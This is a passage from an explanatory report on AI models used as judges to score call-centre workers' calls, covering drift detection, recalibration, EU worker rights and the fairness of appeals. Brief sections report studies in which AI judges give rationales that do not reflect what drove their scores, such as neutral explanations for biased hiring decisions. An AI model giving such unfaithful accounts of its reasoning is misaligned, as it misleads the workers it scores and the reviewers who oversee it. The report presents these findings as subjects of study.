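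If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a stake in a fair game ever grows to 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. With two tests, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often the employer checks. Suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.1 on every anchor, q is 0.5 and λ is 1. Each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.05, so the stake passes 20 times its starting value after 62 anchors. Real scores vary from item to item, so the actual number of anchors would differ. A rubric with more criteria needs a higher threshold.

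A separate test looks for a drop in the scores of new work. The two alarms together give one of three verdicts:

- "none" if neither alarm goes off;
- "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm;
- "system" if only the alarm for new work goes off, or the anchor alarm follows too late.

The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new work, so the alarm for new work may go off first. Li designed the method to monitor AI products. In a call centre, "system" would mean that either the work or the mix of calls had changed.

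Li tested the method on AI-written answers and summaries that people had already rated. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new items, it detected a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the scores of new answers. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

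In half of those 120 runs, however, the quality of the answers had also dropped, and the verdict was still meant to be "judge". So this alarm doesn't prove that the workers did as well as before, and the company still has to work out how much of the change came from the judge and how much from the work, as in Monica's case. Detection is also slow for one person. The change of Gemini version took a median of 498 new items to detect on the answers, which is more than a month's work for someone who takes 400 calls a month, so it makes more sense to run one test for the whole call centre.

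The method assumes that the human scores still represent what the employer wants. If the company deliberately changes its rubric, the judge's scores may start to differ from the old labels for a good reason, and people have to score the anchors again.

### Freezing the judge or moving the threshold

The simplest protection is to keep using the same version. Guo recommends that conferences fix and report the version they use, and test any score threshold against human decisions for each version. An employer could do the same with its bonus threshold. This prevents sudden jumps in scores but not variation between repeated runs of the same version, and it works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

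When a change is unavoidable, the employer can recalibrate by shifting all the scores to match the human ones on the anchors. Sunkavalli tested this with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. Before recalibration, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when human markers had passed them. Recalibrating on 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the model now passed 16% that the human markers had failed. About a quarter of the results were still wrong, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't correct the judge's errors on particular essays.

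Zhang and Yang suggest choosing the remedy by the kind of change. If only the judge's severity has changed, the employer can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the employer has to re-score the work with the new version or stay with the old one. If the scores have bunched together, it shouldn't use the new version at all. The distinction matters for Gemma 4, which scored weak proposals more harshly but strong ones more generously. Adding the same number of points to every score to offset the harshness would have raised the strong proposals' scores even further.

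An employer could also replace the fixed threshold with a rank, such as the top 30%. In Guo's data, when each Claude version selected its own top 30%, the two versions agreed on about 47 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using their raw ratings. But a rank-based bonus leaves out 70% of workers no matter how good they all are, and it gives colleagues a reason not to help each other.

The main objection to freezing a judge is that it keeps the judge's errors. If the old version is too harsh on disputes, the same workers will lose points every month, and all workers will have longer to learn which phrases raise their scores. A newer version may be better even if it disrupts the rankings. Of the six models Zhang and Yang tested on proposals, Gemma 4 came closest to human reviewers' ratings of soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

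This is a strong argument against keeping a judge for years, but a weak one against keeping it until the end of a bonus period. Workers decide how to spend their effort expecting 80 points to mean the same thing in the last week as in the first. In the meantime, a company can test the new version on its anchors and on current calls, then introduce it with a new threshold when the next period starts. A serious error, such as failing workers because the speech recogniser garbles their accents, should be corrected sooner. People can re-score the affected calls straight away while the old version keeps scoring the rest.

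## What EU law lets a scored worker demand

A company may re-score old calls after a bad update simply to be fair. A worker who wants to insist on re-scoring needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a score and get it corrected. In legal terms, she needs notice that an AI judge is scoring her, an explanation of the result, review by a person, and correction of any mistake.

Three EU laws each cover part of what a scored worker can demand. The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on organisations that supply or use AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over data about themselves. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, protects people who work through platforms such as delivery apps.

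| | AI Act | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Article 26(7) and (11) | Articles 13 to 15 | Article 9 |
| Explanation | Article 86 | Article 15(1)(h) | Article 11 |
| Human review | No individual right, but Articles 14 and 26 require human oversight | Article 22(3), for fully automated decisions | Articles 10 and 11 |
| Correction | None | Article 16, for inaccurate data | Article 11, for decisions that infringe the worker's rights |

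Platform workers have the strongest rights. An ordinary employee has no general right under these laws to make her employer change a score because she thinks the AI judge got it wrong.

### Which AI judges are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists high-risk systems, and point 4 covers employment. Part (a) includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Part (b) includes systems intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An AI judge that ranks applicants therefore comes under (a), and one that scores workers' calls comes under (b).

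A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6*, from the European Commission's website on the Act, gives four grounds for this. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
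- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, and performance at work is one of the examples in the GDPR's definition. Scoring a named worker's calls fits that definition closely, so a supplier of AI judges will rarely be able to use the exceptions. It might be able to use one for a tool that checks anonymous calls to see which version of a script works better.

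The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment* page gives the Commission's examples of high-risk and exempt systems, none of which concerns a call centre. A system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk. So is a tutoring platform's system that combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score, then suspends tutors who stay below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. A writing assistant that polishes a manager's finished promotion report is exempt, because the manager has already chosen the rating and the software doesn't change it. That reason wouldn't apply if the software wrote the draft and the manager chose a rating after reading it.

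Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the class depends on what the system is for, and that human oversight is one of the duties that come with being high-risk. The degree of human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that one of the four exceptions applies. The Commission consulted on the draft between May and July 2026.

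### What the AI Act requires of employers

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* says the employer, which the Act calls the deployer, must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do this. These duties fall on companies and don't entitle Monica to have a supervisor listen to a particular call.

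Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the system and to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The logs could matter in a dispute, since they may be the only record of which model version scored a call. The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant. Old coaching notes in a scoring prompt would be hard to defend under that rule, given how often they changed verdicts in the Observe.AI study.

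Paragraph 11 of Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to inform anyone about whom an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions, and that includes job applicants. Guides to the Act disagree on whether employers must tell applicants about an AI judge, probably because paragraph 7 requires employers to inform "workers' representatives and the affected workers" before they use a high-risk system at the workplace, and an applicant is not yet a worker there. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide, correctly lists both duties.

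The Act gives no general right to have a score overturned, to see the rubric's weights or to receive compensation. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that a person who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Many countries were slow to set up these authorities. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

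Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In Germany, for example, works councils already have a say over technology that monitors employees' performance. They could use that influence to negotiate an appeal procedure that no individual employee could demand under the Act.

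### The right to an explanation, and when it starts

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives a worker the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an employer that deploys a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The right applies when the employer makes a decision on the basis of the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the worker, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

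The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI judge, which the GDPR's rule on automated decisions often doesn't cover. It applies to a decision, such as withholding a bonus, but probably not to each of the hundreds of scores behind it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues in an opinion piece that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

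The starting date is hard to establish. Nearly all of the Act's rules on high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, except for one provision about guidelines. Those sections contain Articles 6, 14 and 26. The amendment does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

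| Rule | When it applies to an employer's AI judge |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Classification, human oversight and notice (Articles 6, 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same three rules, if the system is already on the market by then | When its design changes significantly |

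On a simple reading, workers have therefore had a right to an explanation since August. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* supports this with the general point that dates the amendment doesn't specifically address stay the same. The reasons for the delay also fit this reading, because an employer can explain why it withheld a bonus without waiting for a technical standard.

Employers have a good argument that workers can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Article 6, which doesn't apply until then. A worker could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the annex isn't part of the postponed sections.

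The employer's other argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Employers count as operators because they deploy the systems. Read literally, the article blocks Article 86 for every AI judge an employer uses today until its design changes in that way. The worker's best answer is that the recital explaining the exemption is mostly about giving suppliers more time, but the article isn't limited to suppliers.

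A worker can still cite Article 86 in a letter to her employer, but she would be unwise to depend on it until the Court of Justice of the European Union settles the question. The GDPR is the safer basis for a request made before December 2027.

The exemption could last well beyond that date. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no final date for systems sold to private employers. How long their exemption lasts would then depend largely on whether replacing the language model behind a judge is a significant change in design. The amendment doesn't mention model updates, but an update that moves average scores by a tenth of the scale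 surely ought to count. If it does, a supplier could postpone its duties by leaving the judge unchanged, which also protects workers from sudden drops in their scores.

### Emotion in the voice and emotion in the words

Article 5 of the EU AI Act already prohibits employers from using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban matters for call centres because their scoring forms often include questions about empathy and tone.

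Whether a question is lawful depends largely on the data the judge uses to answer it. Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and can include a voice's pitch and rhythm but generally not the words in a transcript.

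The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply this distinction to the ban. Under the guidelines, a call centre breaks the law if it uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but systems that infer emotion from written text fall outside the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the prohibition refers to inferring emotions without mentioning biometric data, so a court could read it more broadly. The Commission's reading is still persuasive because it matches the definition and the Act's stated concern that reading emotions from faces and voices is unreliable.

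For call scoring, the rule works out roughly as follows:

| What the AI judge does | Position under the Commission's guidelines |
| --- | --- |
| Checks the transcript for an apology or an acknowledgement of the problem | Allowed, because it judges words |
| Infers from the transcript that the worker was irritated | Outside the ban, though still high-risk if it evaluates her |
| Infers from her voice that she was irritated | Prohibited |
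| Measures how loudly she spoke, without inferring an emotion | Probably allowed |
| Infers from the customer's voice that the customer was angry | Outside the ban |

Some systems combine speech software with a language model. If the speech software adds a note such as "annoyed tone" to a worker's lines and the language model then reads the transcript, the system as a whole has inferred her emotion from her voice. Splitting the work between two programs shouldn't change that. A model that listens to the recording directly raises the same problem if it is used to score whether she sounded sincere. A cautious employer can score actions instead, such as interrupting the customer.

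The ban on inferring workers' emotions doesn't cover customers' emotions. A call centre may use software to detect a customer's anger, for instance to help the worker respond. The ban also doesn't stop the employer from deducting points from the worker whenever a customer sounds angry to the software, even though this makes her pay depend on someone else's voice. The rules for high-risk systems will still apply.

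The guidelines allow an employer to use emotion recognition to train staff, provided the results don't reach the personnel department and can't affect assessment or promotion. An employer would struggle to meet those conditions if the coaching score appeared on the same screen as the worker's monthly evaluation. The ban also covers recruitment, so an AI judge may not rate an applicant's nervousness from her voice or face in a recorded interview.

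### When a score counts as a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

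Employers will find the exceptions hard to rely on. Consent must be freely given, and a worker who fears for her job can't easily refuse. A contract may tie a bonus to quality, but that doesn't make it necessary for a machine alone to measure quality when supervisors used to do it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception so that a company could use it even where a person could have made the decision.

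European data protection authorities have advised that a decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing if a manager approves it only as a formality. To avoid this, an employer needs a manager who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data.

The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method in general terms, but would not reveal the weights it used. It argued that it only produced the score and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender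 couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

This reasoning fits a recruiter that buys scores from an outside company and interviews only the people at the top. It less clearly applies where an employer runs its own AI judge, or pays a supplier to run one on its instructions, because the employer is then already responsible for both the score and the decision, and there is no gap for the Court to close. But a worker can point out that a low score harms her in the same way whoever produces it. The ruling also relied on evidence that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so an employer whose managers regularly depart from the AI's scores is in a much better position than one whose managers never do.

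### What an employer has to explain

Article 15 gives every worker and applicant the right to access their personal data. The employer normally has one month to answer. For a call-centre worker, the data should include her scores and the judge's comments about her. Call transcripts also contain customers' data, so the employer may have to remove some details. If the employer makes an automated decision under Article 22, it must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

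The Court explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the data company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

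Part of this explanation is easy to give when the score comes from a rubric. The employer can tell Monica that she got 30 points because the judge marked the problem unresolved, and that a different answer would have given her 70. Explaining why the judge marked it unresolved is harder, because the judge's written rationale might not describe what influenced its answer. Karvonen and Marks found that hiring models wrote neutral explanations for biased decisions. A counterfactual test is more reliable. If removing an old coaching note changes the judge's answer from "no" to "yes", Monica learns something about the procedure actually applied that she would not find in the rationale. The Court has not required companies to run such tests, but they fit its suggestion well.

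The GDPR's right to correction is narrower. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A candidate can have them corrected if, for example, someone mixed up the scripts, but can't use data protection law to improve wrong answers afterwards. By analogy, Monica could demand a correction if the speech recogniser changed her "can't" into "can", or if the system gave her a colleague's call. She would have a much weaker case for correcting a judgment that she showed too little empathy.

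A scored worker can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, and claim compensation for damage caused by a GDPR breach. None of these guarantees that a new assessment will be more favourable.

### Platform workers

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to bring the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers employees and self-employed people who work through a digital labour platform, whether they deliver meals or answer customer calls from home. It applies only if the platform organises the work and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. An ordinary call centre with its own staff is outside the directive even if it uses the same scoring software as a platform.

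The directive combines rights that other workers have only piecemeal. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and the main criteria those systems apply. They must explain decisions that such a system makes or supports, and give written reasons when they suspend an account or refuse payment. If the worker asks for a review, a person at the platform must reply within two weeks. If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it no longer can, pay compensation.

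A human must also make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. The tutoring platform in the Commission's example, which suspends people automatically after three weeks of low scores, would break this rule. The directive also prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This prohibition is broader than the AI Act's ban as the Commission reads it. It isn't limited to biometric data, so a platform's AI judge could not lawfully infer a worker's irritation even from a transcript.

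A directive usually takes effect through national law. If a country misses the deadline for adopting that law, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### A bonus, a promotion and a rejected application

Suppose Monica works for a company in Ireland and misses a bonus because her monthly average score is 77 and the bonus requires 80. Payroll uses the score without anyone checking it. If the bonus is a meaningful part of her pay, Article 22 very probably applies. She can ask for her scores, the judge's comments, and an explanation of how they led to the result, and she can ask for a person to reconsider that result. She could also ask whether the company changed the model that month. The words "actually applied" support that request, although no ruling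 has yet dealt with a model update.

If a supervisor properly reviews her disputed calls before payroll runs, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and she keeps only the right of access and, once it takes effect, Article 86. EU law doesn't award her the bonus in either case. To get it, she would have to show that she earned it under her contract or national employment law.

The second worker is a software engineer whose company bought a tool to find faults in code and now uses its scores when choosing people for promotion. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's risk class depends on the purpose its supplier intended, so the supplier may have been right to treat the tool as low-risk. But under Article 25, a company that changes a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. From December 2027, the employer could therefore be responsible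 for documentation and testing that it cannot do by itself.

Three senior engineers make the promotion decision after reading her work, and the score is one of several things they consider, so Article 22 doesn't help her much. She might be able to use SCHUFA if the panel had never promoted anyone with a score below a certain level. Otherwise Article 86 is her best route once it clearly applies, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. She would learn what part the score played and the main reasons for the decision, but not necessarily her colleagues' scores, which she would need in order to tell whether the panel treated her worse than others.

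The third person applies for a job, and software rejects her before anyone reads her CV. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects. If the employer relies on the contract exception, she can demand that a person look at her application. The employer should also have told her about the automated decision when it collected her data. From December 2027, it must also give notice under the AI Act, even if the system only assists a recruiter, unless the exemption for older systems applies.

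Explaining an applicant's rejection is difficult because her rank depends on the other applicants. The employer could tell her that one more year of experience would have put her on the shortlist. But if many applicants were nearly tied, the true explanation might be that the same model would have shortlisted her on a second run. She has no right to the job or to an interview, and by the time a person reconsiders her CV, the employer may have filled the post.

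### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions to be fully automated, provided people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The United States has no equivalent federal right, so challenges rely mainly on discrimination law, alongside state and local rules such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring tools. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The most important case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants allege that the software company's screening tools discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed people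 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse permission for wider class actions. It argued that its customers made the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated, and the hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills.

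## Whether workers can get a wrong score corrected

A right to human review helps a scored worker only if the review can change a wrong score. The most direct evidence on how such reviews work in practice comes from Britain. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers and interviews with union representatives across eight call centres in telecoms and finance.

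In the survey, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, in which software classifies the attitude or emotion in what people say. Union representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. If variable pay is a tenth of her earnings, that is up to 4% of the total.

Some workers said that their scores had dropped since the software arrived and that nobody had explained why. Managers and suppliers typically assured them that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. Many representatives suspected that it also responded to tone and accent, or put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. In some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but in others a review was hard to get. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked.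 Feelings about the software were less negative where workers could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

Union representatives can usually tell whether a review procedure exists and whether people can use it. They can't establish that scores were wrong without someone re-scoring the calls. A score might drop because the software misreads an accent, or because the supervisor who used to score the worker heard only a few of their better calls. Representatives also hear more from members with grievances than from those without. Employers who let managers correct scores may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain why their workers feel less negative.

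Workers can also value an appeal that doesn't change the outcome. *FareShare* (2025), a project with organisers who help drivers challenge their removal from work apps, found that drivers particularly valued feeling "heard, understood, and respected". Conversely, *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies in which more accurate AI evaluation did not by itself make employees see it as fairer. An employer therefore can't use workers' satisfaction with an appeals process to judge whether it fixes mistakes. To fix mistakes, the explanation has to reflect why the judge gave the score, the reviewer has to be willing to overrule it, and the worker has to know enough to object.

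### Whether the stated reason explains the score

An AI judge's rationale can change even when the work hasn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to choose between two summaries of a document. In most tests, both summaries made the same points in different words. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers first swapped the labels, then revealed the true ones, leaving the summaries unchanged. The models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

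Even when a label didn't change a model's verdict, it sometimes affected the explanation. Mistral 7B's explanations echoed the label in about 43% of such cases, according to an automatic comparison of wording. The figure was 25–35% for a Llama model and 10% or less for the other three models.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced these effects by making the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before it gave any verdict. The notes were then locked, and the judge had to score from them alone. The models changed their verdicts after the true labels appeared in only 5% to 22% of cases. Simply telling a judge to consider each criterion did not have the same benefit. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 9 to 14 percentage points under that instruction, 4 to 11 with no special instruction, and 0 to 2 with locked notes.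 Observe.AI's prompt partly resembles the locked-notes method because it asks for evidence before the answer.

These models are old and small, and the summaries are so similar that every choice is close. The percentages therefore probably overstate how easily a current judge would change its verdict on a clearly good or bad call. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error.

An AI judge's rationale can be accurate and still not justify the score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. A similar mismatch could hurt a call-centre worker if the judge correctly noticed a small slip but took off too many points. She needs to see how many points the rubric deducts for that slip.

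Reading the rationale more closely won't settle what influenced the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint from its prompt without using it, or mention it only to reject it. A counterfactual test is a better check. Human explanations have a similar weakness. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that legal rules requiring officials to give their true reasons have limited effect, because it is hard to see how an official reached a decision.

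### Whether the reviewer will overrule the judge

People who make decisions with AI advice often follow it even when it is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen resumes for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants picked both white candidates for high-status jobs, as estimated by a statistical model.

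| Simulated AI recommendations | Picked both white candidates |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Only the white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group's candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Participants with a low opinion of the advice were only partly protected from its influence. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when an extreme bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes.

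The experiment's results apply best to close calls, where a reviewer has no strong view and has already seen the AI's recommendation. They don't show that a reviewer would uphold an obvious mistake. The four qualified candidates were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following it never meant choosing someone clearly worse. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and unlike reviewers hearing an appeal, they had no applicant telling them what was wrong with the recommendation.

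Professionals may behave differently. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the centre's policy group, reports that they were just as likely to follow the biased advice as the fair advice. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasizes that they largely ignored the AI. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that getting reviewers to disagree more often isn't enough, because an appeal works only if the reviewer overturns wrong scores more often than right ones.

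Some evidence suggests that people can improve on an AI's choices when they work without it. On a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched for candidates by hand produced lists fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and more deliberation led to fairer lists (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026)). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that seeing a score can anchor a reviewer's judgment, and that reviewers may look for confirmation instead of reassessing the evidence.

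A call centre could reduce both problems by having the reviewer listen to the recording and answer the disputed question before seeing the AI's verdict. It could also mix the appealed calls with others, since a reviewer who knows a call is under appeal can guess that the AI failed it. After answering, the reviewer would read the worker's objection and decide whether to change her answer.

Even when a careful reviewer disagrees with an AI judge's score, the score may be right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. A candidate who appealed one of the AI scores would have lost or gained points depending on which examiner reviewed it. When a score affects someone's job, a second independent reviewer is worth the cost.

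### Knowing enough to object

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that a candidate who learns only that a system rejected her has nothing to challenge. A call-centre worker who sees only a monthly average is in much the same position. She could check the calls herself, but listening to 400 calls of 20 minutes each would take 133 hours, most of a working month. To object in practice, she needs a list of the answers that lost her points, with the relevant transcript lines and access to the recording.

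A complete description of an AI judge's behaviour may not help a worker get a wrong score corrected. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a method that summarized how an AI judge detected harmful text. The summaries matched the judge's behaviour closely, but people struggled to understand them.

An explanation of a decision can also be true but useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has too much in assets and already has a suitable home of its own. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model tells the family only about the assets, so the family reduces them, applies again and is refused again because of the home.

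Changing the changeable facts that an explanation cites can reverse a refusal only if they include at least one fact from every minimal set of facts that would be enough for a refusal. In the housing case, the assets alone are enough for a refusal, and so is the home. If an explanation cites only the assets, changing them cannot reverse the decision.

The same thing can happen on a call-centre form with two critical questions, where failing either one fails the whole evaluation. If the judge wrongly marks a worker down on both but the explanation mentions only one, she can win her appeal on that question and still have a failed call.

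Arunkumar V tested how 20 models explained refusals under seven sets of rules, including American benefit rules and rules for access to computer systems. When several reasons could apply, the five commercial models' explanations cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had been below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. These refusals followed exact rules, unlike a judge's answer to "did the worker resolve the issue?" But an employer can easily list every failed question, because the questions are already marked on the form.

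### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose ten workers take 400 calls each in a month, and an AI judge passes or fails every call. If 5% of the 4,000 verdicts are wrong, the judge makes 200 errors. If workers appeal 1% of the verdicts, they file 40 appeals. Even if every appeal concerns a real error and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 160 errors remain, so appeals can correct at most 20% of the judge's errors.

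The likely result is lower. The share of errors that appeals correct is

share corrected = (a × p × r) / e

where a is the share of verdicts that workers appeal, p is the share of appeals that concern a real error, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects such an error, and e is the judge's error rate. If half the appeals are justified and reviewers correct 80% of those, the share is (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.05 = 8%, or 16 errors out of 200. Workers also have no reason to appeal a bad call that the judge passed. If half the errors are of that kind, appeals will leave at least 100 of them in place however many people complain.

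Appeals can't reveal the error rate either. Suppose 30 of the 40 appeals succeed. All three call centres below would produce that result.

| Wrong verdicts in the month | Error rate | Share of wrong verdicts that workers appealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 3% |

The 75% success rate covers only the cases workers chose to appeal. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a study of appeals in online retail, describes a test set of 27 cases in which 19 appeals (70%) succeeded, but that doesn't mean 70% of the company's original decisions were wrong. To estimate the error rate, an employer has to check a random sample of verdicts, including ones nobody disputed.

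A lack of appeals is equally hard to interpret. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses an AI system to score its staff's calls about wills, probate and estates. In October 2026, a whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". According to Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, the firm has received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and staff did not mention it negatively in a recent survey. The system reportedly assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. If it were right 99% of the time on each of 50 aspects, and its errors were independent, about 39% of calls would still contain a mistake. The lack of complaints is some evidence about staff's grievances but very little evidence about the system's accuracy, because staff may think such mistakes too small to report, fail to notice them, or worry about how a complaint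 would look.

### The employer's case for limiting appeals

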